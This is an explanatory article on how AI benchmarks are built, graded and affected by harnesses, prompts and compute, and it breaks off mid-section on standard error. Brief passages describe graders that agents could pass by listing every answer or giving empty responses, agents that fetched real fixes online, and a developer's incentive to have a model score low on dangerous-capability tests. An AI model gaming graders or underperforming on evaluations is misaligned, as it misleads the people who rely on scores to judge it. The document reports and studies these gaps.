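# How AI benchmarks measure models and direct their development

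## What a benchmark is and where the practice came from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over the years, and companies quote the scores when they announce a new model. Some benchmarks are meant instead to help a developer or a government judge whether a model is safe to release. Many benchmarks resemble school exams, and one of the best known consists of exam practice questions.

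Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the benchmark MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its questions come from material posted online for exams such as the US Medical Licensing Exam, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). One question concerns a 33-year-old man whose thyroid was removed because of cancer. He bled during the operation, and afterwards his blood calcium is too low. Damage to which vessel would explain the low calcium? The options are (A) a branch of the costocervical trunk, (B) a branch of the external carotid artery, (C) a branch of the thyrocervical trunk and (D) a tributary of the internal jugular vein. The answer is C, because the glands that regulate calcium sit behind the thyroid and get most of their blood from the thyrocervical trunk.

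The question with its four options is an *item*, and the stored "C" is its *answer key*. Software called the *harness* turns the item into a prompt, sends it to the model and collects the response. Suppose the model writes a paragraph about blood supply that ends with the letter C. The *grader*, here a few lines of code that look for a letter, finds the C, compares it with the key and records a 1. If the model had chosen B, or put its C somewhere the code does not look, the grader would have recorded a 0.

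The harness does this for all 14,042 test questions, which cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The score is the average of the ones and zeros, so the question about the thyroid patient counts for about 0.007 of a percentage point. Random guessing scores 25%. In 2020 most models did little better than that, though the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that human experts would score roughly 90%. The score then goes onto a *leaderboard*, a public table that ranks models, and from there into slides for shareholders. By mid-2024 the leading models all scored near 88%, too close together for MMLU to distinguish them any longer.

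Researchers define "benchmark" slightly differently. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) count the leaderboard as one of a benchmark's four parts, along with the problem, the data and the metric. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add the social condition that a community must adopt the benchmark as its shared way of comparing methods. By that standard, a dataset with a scoring rule is not yet a benchmark if only its creators use it.

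### Training data and test data

Models learn from examples. In the classical set-up, a researcher who wants a program to read handwritten digits collects labelled images and splits them into a training set and a test set. The program learns from the training set, and the researcher holds back the test set to score it afterwards. MNIST, a digit benchmark from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

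The split is necessary because a lookup table that stores every training image with its label would score perfectly on the training set, yet it couldn't label any new image. Only testing it on images outside the table would reveal this failure.

It is less obvious why the same procedure should work for methods that nobody understands. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error of a model *f* as an average over the *n* test items:

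R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its key, and ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is then 1 minus this error. The researcher wants to know the expected error, which is the average over every item that could have come from the same source. The measured error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test items meet three conditions. They must be independent of the model, so nobody may have used them to build it. They must also be independent draws from the same source, and there must be enough of them.

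None of these conditions depends on how *f* works, so the estimate is just as good whether *f* is three hand-written rules or a network with a billion adjustable numbers. One test set can also serve many models. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound from probability theory, 10,000 items are enough to estimate one model's true accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a thousand models at once, the margin grows only to 2.3 points, provided that nobody looked at the test results while building the models.

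Textbooks advise keeping test data locked away, but in practice researchers put it on the internet and checked their scores repeatedly as they tried new ideas. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) recounts that a 1973 textbook already called this "training on the testing data". Contest organisers can guard against it with a second hidden test set. In its $1 million contest for predicting film ratings, which ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix used half of some three million secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

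Most benchmarks had no such protection, yet the damage was smaller than the theory suggested. Barocas and colleagues describe how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new images, a drop equal to about five years of progress, but the order of the models barely changed. Moritz Hardt concludes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarking produces reliable rankings but not reliable scores. The evidence is mostly about image classifiers, and Hardt does not extend the claim to today's language models.

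### From speech recognition to agents

The word "benchmark" came from computer purchasing. Raji and colleagues report that in the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran the same sample programs on several machines to decide which to order. The idea of shared test data is about as old. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Bill Highleyman worked out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and mailed the dataset to other researchers.

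This became a habit because of an argument about money. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing the field of speech recognition of relying on glamour and deceit. Pierce wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that failed in some obscure way, and that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment". According to Mark Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the letter was devastating for US research, and Jelinek's group at IBM found a way around it by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, using an automatically calculated metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but later they were testing themselves every hour.

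The practice began on a small scale, as *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) shows. People read aloud sentences about managing naval resources, each about eight words long and drawn from a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words. The organisers had planned to use 1,200 test sentences but cut this to 100 because processing took so long. In the main test of recognition across different voices, ten speakers supplied ten sentences each. A sentence was correct only if the system got every word, and sentences it failed to parse still counted in the total. In a separate live test, the systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

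Test material has found its way into the systems under test since the DARPA benchmarks began. The rules forbade tuning a system to the test sentences but let researchers reuse them to show the effect of different grammars or algorithms. Pallett conceded that such extensive reuse "constitutes training on test material". Both main participants, Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN, also had the full list of sentences from which the organisers drew the test, and used some grammars fitted to that list.

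Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents the 1987 test as a defeat that helped bring on a long winter in AI funding, because the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. Liberman's account is nearly the opposite. He says the tests gave DARPA proof of slow, steady progress, which kept speech and language work funded for decades. Barocas and colleagues also place the funding winter before the tests, as the reason for them. Liberman's version seems the better one, at least for speech.

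In 1987, a score measured how well a system transcribed a particular kind of sentence, and transcription was a task the funder wanted done. Scores took on a broader meaning as machine learning adopted the method. That same year David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began to offer a collection of small datasets for download. The most popular came to be one with measurements of 150 iris flowers. Almost none of the thousands of people who used it cared about irises. They wanted to test their algorithms. Researchers came to treat a good score as evidence that a method worked, and good scores on several unrelated datasets as evidence that it was general.

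ImageNet supported the same inference on a far larger scale. It is a collection of more than 14 million images that online workers labelled by hand, and from 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per image, and its error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning error in 2010 was 28.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, had an error of 16.4%, while a strong team from Oxford had 27.0%. (An AlexNet entry trained with extra images reached 15.3%.) The test was widely accepted, so a gap that size was hard to dispute, and it set off the turn to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

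ImageNet also made it common to compare models with people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate on the task at about 5%. The winning network in 2015 had an error rate of 3.57%, and people began to use the word "superhuman". But the score only measured performance on a particular set of 1,000 categories, of which 118 were breeds of dog and three were kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%, but people continued to treat the score as a measure of progress in vision as a whole.

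In language benchmarks, generality became the stated aim. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined a varied set of existing language tasks into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Some of the tasks deliberately came with little training data, so that a model would do well only if it applied what it had learned elsewhere. This is reasonable to test, as Raji and colleagues grant, since a person who knows English can use it for any task in English. They object to the benchmark's name and how people interpreted it. DARPA's method suited tasks with a clear practical use, against which the test could be checked. "Language understanding" has no such use, and the tasks in GLUE were largely the ones that happened to be available. It became much harder to judge *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the ability in the benchmark's name, once the names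 referred to such broad abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues went further with MMLU, which they offered as a measure of the breadth and depth of a model's "academic and professional understanding". They also dropped the training set that all competitors had previously shared. Language models have already been trained on a large part of the internet, and MMLU supplies only a handful of example questions per subject. Hardt points out that this weakens the logic of the split between training and test data, because nobody outside the company knows what its model was trained on. Competitors used to meet the first of the three conditions, that the test items played no part in building the model, by following the rules. For questions taken from public websites, outsiders now mostly have to trust that the condition holds. A model may also score higher because it had more training on that kind of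 exam.

Most recently, benchmarks have begun to test *agents*, models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. In SWE-bench, for example, the model gets a bug report from a real software project and has to repair the code. Besides passing along the task, the harness gives the model a working computer environment, limits which tools it may use and stops it when time or money runs out. People tend to read the resulting score as the share of a job that AI can do, a bolder and more concrete claim than "understanding". But the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

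### Formats and purposes

Current benchmarks mostly use one of four formats, which differ in what the grader has to work with. *Multiple choice*, as in MMLU, is the easiest to grade and requires no interpretation, but the right answer is always among the options, and a model can earn points by guessing blindly. With *free answers*, the model has to produce the answer itself. Software can check a number or a name against the key, as long as it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, but a person or another model has to judge a paragraph.

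*Programs checked by tests* get around part of this difficulty. The grader runs the model's code and checks whether it behaves correctly, so nobody has to list every right answer. The tests serve as the answer key, and the score can only be as good as they are. Mathematical proofs in a formal language work similarly, with proof-checking software as the grader.

*Preference votes* require no answer key. On the site LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types any request, sees responses from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. This stretches the definition of a benchmark because the tasks are whatever users type, but developers treat the resulting leaderboard like any other. The ratings reflect what people like, which can differ from what is correct.

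Benchmarks also differ in purpose. A *capability benchmark* measures what a model can do. A *safety benchmark* measures harmful behaviour, resistance to misuse or dangerous abilities, and the two kinds overlap when the ability being measured is dangerous. MMLU, for example, includes questions on virology. A high score on them is good news for someone building a medical tutor and possibly bad news for someone worried about engineered viruses, even though the questions, answer key and grader are the same. The developer's incentives also depend on the purpose of the test. On a capability benchmark, the company wants a high score and will work hard to get the best performance out of its model, which is called *elicitation*. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient for the company, which can get one from a capable model without any skill.

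## How test questions are written, checked and marked

Benchmark designers start with an ability they want to measure, such as scientific reasoning. Because nobody can observe it directly, they choose a task to stand for it, such as answering hard chemistry questions. They find or write the questions, store an answer key, ask specialists to check it and perhaps measure how well people do. Then they choose a grader. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that designers often make these choices without justifying them, and that publishing only an overall score hides their mistakes. If a model scores 70%, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model got the other 30% wrong or some of the answers in the key are wrong.

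The cheapest source of test questions is an existing exam, because it comes with the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU this way. Other designers pay specialists to write new questions, which is slow, or take tasks from records of real work, as SWE-bench does with bug reports. A model can also write the questions, though researchers have doubts about their quality.

Answer keys copied from elsewhere can be unreliable. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 of the benchmark's questions by hand and published the corrected set as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The errors cluster in certain subjects, and virology was the worst. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% were flawed, including 33% with an incorrect key, 14% that were unclear, and 4% with more than one right answer. A model's MMLU virology score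 is therefore a poor indicator of dangerous knowledge.

An error rate of 6.5% was tolerable while models scored far below the ceiling. Once the leading models reached 88%, faulty questions could account for roughly half of the 12 points they were still missing.

### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Rein and colleagues used a more careful process for GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry introduced in 2023. Each writer had a PhD or was studying for one, and wrote questions in their own field with explanations of the answers. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer each question, and the writer used their comments to revise it. Finally, skilled non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, tried to answer it with plenty of time and access to the web. Ideally, the experts would get the question right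 and the non-experts would get it wrong.

Both halves of that rule are needed. A question that clever people with a search engine fail may be hard or nonsensical, but if an independent expert also arrives at the stored answer, it probably makes sense. The experts did much better than the non-experts but still missed many questions. GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually quote, is a stricter selection of questions on which the experts agreed with the key and most non-experts did not. This selection also excludes sound questions that an expert happened to get wrong, some of which may have been the hardest.

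Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used AI models to check that its questions were hard enough, where GPQA had used non-experts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI ran the project together, and in September 2024 they were asking specialists everywhere for questions that the best models would get wrong. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, has said that the idea followed a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. The prize money totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail.

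*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to review only if the models failed it or, on multiple choice, did worse than random guessing. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds. However, reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, a short time for questions meant to be at the edge of human knowledge.

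The public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer. The organisers also keep a private set to see whether a model does suspiciously well on the public one. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature in January, that they created the benchmark because models were passing 90% on tests like MMLU.

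### How a difficulty filter collects errors

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly makes a test harder, but it also tends to retain questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly will not match the key, so the filter records a failure and keeps the question.

Suppose contributors send in 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the other 950 and match none of the wrong keys. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and no faulty ones. It leaves 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the error rate has gone from 5% to about 21%, although nobody has made a new mistake. These figures are illustrative, but the effect is general. If a share *e* of the drafts is faulty and the models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

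e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The better the models, the worse this gets:

| Share of sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | about 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | about 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | about 34% |

In practice a model will sometimes match a wrong key, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author, which slightly reduces the effect. If the models matched 5 of the 50 wrong keys, the error rate would still be 19%.

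Expert review is supposed to remove the faulty questions, but to bring their share from 21% back to 5%, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 without rejecting a single sound question. Checking them takes real work, because the best models have just failed them. The same arithmetic applies to GPQA, since non-experts will also fail a question with a wrong answer key. GPQA's protection is that experts had to answer the questions themselves, which is a much stricter check than reading someone else's solution and judging it plausible.

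### What the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, ran its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that many of the answer keys looked wrong. It then used human reviewers and AI to check the keys against published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% were incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues later did their own check, in which their experts disagreed with about 18% of the keys in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across the whole benchmark.

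Even careful contributors could have produced a final set with a 15% error rate. The model filter let through about 19% of the attempts. If the later reviews removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an error rate of about 3% among the attempts would have been enough.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts weighed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to settle them.

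Many of the corrections are to the written explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scoring, and others repair garbled notation, so three quarters of the keys are not necessarily wrong. Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the share of the draft that is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the chip and rounding errors occur. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the theory predicts. An engineer who has seen rounding errors lower the share on real hardware might prefer the original key.

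Zhai and colleagues measured how much the errors affected scores by testing leading models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Scores rose by 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer key had changed. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

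One reason to discount this somewhat is that models helped find the suspect questions and propose repairs, so the new answer keys may favour the answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in their results table gained no more than its competitors.

The corrections barely changed the order of the models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 40.4% before them and 48.2% after, and the models behind it stayed in the same order, except that one tie was broken. Hardt described the same pattern for image benchmarks, where rankings held up better than scores. On the corrected questions alone, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from well behind Gemini to ahead of it.

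Wrong answer keys also distorted HLE's second measurement, whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. GPT-5.2's calibration error, where 0 would be perfect, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from questions where it was sure of its answer and the key was wrong.

Auditing 2,500 questions by hand takes a lot of work, but there are easier ways to find the ones that may be flawed. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the question is probably flawed. To look for that pattern, researchers need each model's result on each item, which developers seldom publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* comes with an archive for this purpose, containing 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items.

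HLE's organisers have since started a regularly updated version, and in September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, now lists the original HLE and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses HLE-Diamond instead. On HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The Chinese models score much lower, with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at 44.9%.

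According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, every reported score on the original was still below 30% in June 2025. Cleaner questions explain part of the rise, but the corrections by Zhai and colleagues raised scores by only about 10 points. Most of the rise must therefore have another cause, unless the 1,000 chosen questions are also much easier than the rest.

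### Comparing models with people

A score of 80% is easier to interpret alongside human scores on the same questions, but those scores depend on who was tested. GPQA has separate baselines for experts and non-experts because its designers needed both groups to select the questions. A model that beats the non-experts may still be far behind the experts. The experts also answered only questions in their own field, so a model that matches the chemists in chemistry and the physicists in physics does what hardly any person can, even if its average is no higher than theirs.

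Human scores are biased when the same people are used to choose the questions and to set the baseline. GPQA Diamond favours questions that the experts got right and the non-experts got wrong, so the experts' score on it is too high and the non-experts' score is too low. A fair baseline would need new people who had no part in the selection.

The same goes for the models used to filter HLE. They were bound to score close to zero when it came out, because the organisers had removed nearly every question they could answer. Those first scores made the models look less capable than they would have on similarly difficult questions chosen another way.

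No single person could answer all of HLE, whose questions come from dozens of fields, so the nearest thing it has to a human reference score is the rate at which experts dispute its answer key. If they are right to dispute 15.4% of the answers, someone who knew everything would score about 85% on the original set. A model that scored 95% would be reproducing mistakes in the key, and the source of those mistakes would be worth investigating.

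*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, avoids much of this by using 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one of them, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The team chose starting prompts that were simple, easy to relate to and surprising for a leading model to fail, and built a family of four related prompts around each. The top five models get 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and most of the remaining errors across all 18 models tested come from misreading pictures. Choosing prompts partly because it would be surprising for a model to fail them could also favour ones with wrong keys, as HLE's filter did, but these would soon be noticed because most people can check the answers.

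### Choosing a grader

Exact matching is the cheapest way to grade. It gives consistent results, unaffected by preferences about style, but it checks only what the programmer thought of. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a serious example of this problem in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. For some tasks the grader searched the response for the right piece of text, so an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. They calculated that this could inflate performance by 40%. In other tasks an agent could pass with an empty response. Software tests for code can have similar gaps.

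Exact matching does not work for a legal memo or a page of medical advice, because good responses can differ widely. For these, designers write a *rubric*, a list of the things a response should contain, with marks for each. If the thyroid question from MMLU asked for an explanation instead of a letter, a rubric might give two marks for naming the glands that regulate calcium and one for saying where their blood comes from, and deduct marks for a dangerous recommendation. A specialist marking with a rubric can recognise a good answer that the rubric's author did not foresee. But specialists are expensive, they disagree with each other, and they have to be paid again for every new model.

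Models now often mark the answers. A model does some or all of the grading in benchmarks that make up at least 30% of Artificial Analysis's main index. One of these benchmarks has 100 tasks about long PDF documents. A model checks each response against a rubric, and the response counts only if it satisfies every point. Another benchmark, on coding, uses both software tests and a model with a rubric, and a response that fails any essential check scores zero.

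A model is a much more trustworthy judge when it has the answer key. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to mark HLE, but the models didn't need to know the answers themselves. They only had to decide whether a response meant the same as the stored answer. That leaves much less room for error, although the marking will still be wrong wherever the key is wrong. Zhu and colleagues also looked at WebArena, a test of web browsing whose designers had not checked how accurate their model judge was, and put the resulting overestimate at between 1.4% and 5.2%, much less than the 40% from careless text matching.

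Judge models have been less reliable when they have no answer key and must decide which response is better. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed judges pairs of responses in both orders. GPT-4, the best judge they tried, gave the same verdict both times in only about two thirds of cases. When they made a response longer without adding information, Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the longer version more than 90% of the time. Judges also seemed to favour their own responses, though the evidence was thin.

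Those models are long obsolete, and today's judges are not necessarily as bad, but the problems persisted in the next generation. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of answer order was systematic. Other measurements in 2025 showed that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were more confident in their verdicts than their accuracy justified. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) submitted the same response to every question, and it won a large share of its comparisons.

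Some of these problems are easy to fix. A designer can show each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same, adjust the scores for length, or take a majority vote among judges from different companies. In *A survey on LLM-as-a-judge*, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of remedies and found that swapping the order and voting over repeated judgments worked well, while several other popular remedies did not fully work.

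None of these remedies helps a judge that cannot tell which answer is right. Tan and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of responses, one objectively correct and one incorrect, and GPT-4o picked the correct one only slightly more often than chance. A stronger model would do better, but benchmark designers want questions that the strongest models still fail, and a judge without an answer key is likely to be unreliable on those too.

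Designers also have to decide how to score a blank answer. HLE's main score, like most, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, counts how many questions a model gets right and separately measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

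## How test settings and chance change a score

One model can have several scores on the same benchmark, even when the questions, answer key and grader are fixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, when it runs in a standardised harness called SEAL. It scores 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the SEAL harness. Anyone who compared one model's SEAL score with another's Claude Code score could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

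### Prompts and connections

The wording of the prompt now makes little difference to the score on a simple test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular evaluation tools use different prompts even for the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond. Some prompts include an instruction to think step by step, and some require a last line in a fixed format. The default *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is, ranges from 0 to 1 across the four tools.

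Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores vary about that much even with the same settings, because the test has only 198 questions. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own scores on the benchmark closely match its independent runs.

How a tester accesses a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Several companies may sell access to the same open model, and Epoch AI got different GPQA Diamond scores depending on which company it used. Some returned empty or cut-off responses, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. A harness that counts these errors as wrong answers makes the model look worse than it is. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench, the customer-service test, between its own interface and the one most companies support.

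τ-bench also needs a second model to play the customer. In an experiment described by Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points with the choice of that second model.

### Harnesses and hardware

Besides limiting an agent's tools, the harness controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see and what happens when a response runs too long. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar ability does.

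Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, noted that almost all the evidence for large harness effects came from running each combination of model and harness once, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from chance. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning an identical combination, while switching the model changed 26%.

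Some pairings of model and harness did make a clear difference. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the harness OpenCode than in the other two, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Yet on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness.

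Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when the model had to search for the policy itself. The exact order is unreliable because each combination of model and harness had only 156 cases, and the margins of error overlap between models ranked next to each other.

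Liu and Han's evidence is better controlled, and it suggests that a large gap between mature harnesses usually means that a particular model and harness work badly together. A poor fit between harness and benchmark can lower scores even more. In another study they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Zhang and colleagues' claim covers only models of similar ability, so Liu and Han's results do not refute it. The weakest of Liu and Han's seven models solved about 11 of the hard tasks and the strongest about 37, so switching models was bound to change many outcomes.

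Internet access is another setting that can change what a test measures. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because the agent had downloaded the real fix from the project's website in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The computing resources available during a test can also change a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before.

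One of these tasks requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before they start on the solution. Others avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch. The limit therefore affects whether the test favors models that work economically or models that make good use of plentiful resources. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

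Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting its limits. Version 4.0 gives the agent eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never use up. The main version number now goes up whenever the tasks or resources change, to show that old scores no longer count and every model must be rerun.

### Thinking budgets

Models usually reason in writing before they answer, and agents do so for hours. The harness limits this reasoning to a set number of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level. They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right.

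Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath kept rising well past the usual token budgets, while scores on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, levelled off early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. According to AISI, more thinking helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains required larger and larger budget increases.

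The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI tracks a model's *time horizon* on hacking tasks, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, it is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so the trend in time horizon over the past year's models is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens.

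### One attempt or several

A developer can also give the model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The resulting score is called *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to estimate it reliably. They ran more attempts than they needed, *n* per task, and counted the correct ones, *c*. Then they calculated the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts would include at least one success, and averaged it over all tasks:

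pass@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those choices contain only failures. The task contributes 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, to pass@5 and 30% to pass@1.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. Using the same harness throughout, the model solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt on average, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

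These figures also show that the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 88% of tasks, and all five would succeed on 0.5%. Both percentages are far from what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. More attempts do not help with the tasks the model almost never solves.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues showed this with an improved version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When they generated 100 attempts per problem and used the benchmark's own tests to find a working one, the model solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest confidence score, it solved 44.5%. Pass@k suits a mathematician with proof-checking software, or a hacker who can see whether a break-in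 worked. A company whose agent handles refunds would learn more from the share of tasks the agent gets right every time.

### When a lead could be luck

Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions and model B scores 76%, with identical settings. A different set of 500 questions on the same subject would have produced slightly different scores. The *standard error* measures roughly how far a score typically lands from the one the model would get on an endless supply of such questions. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

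SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

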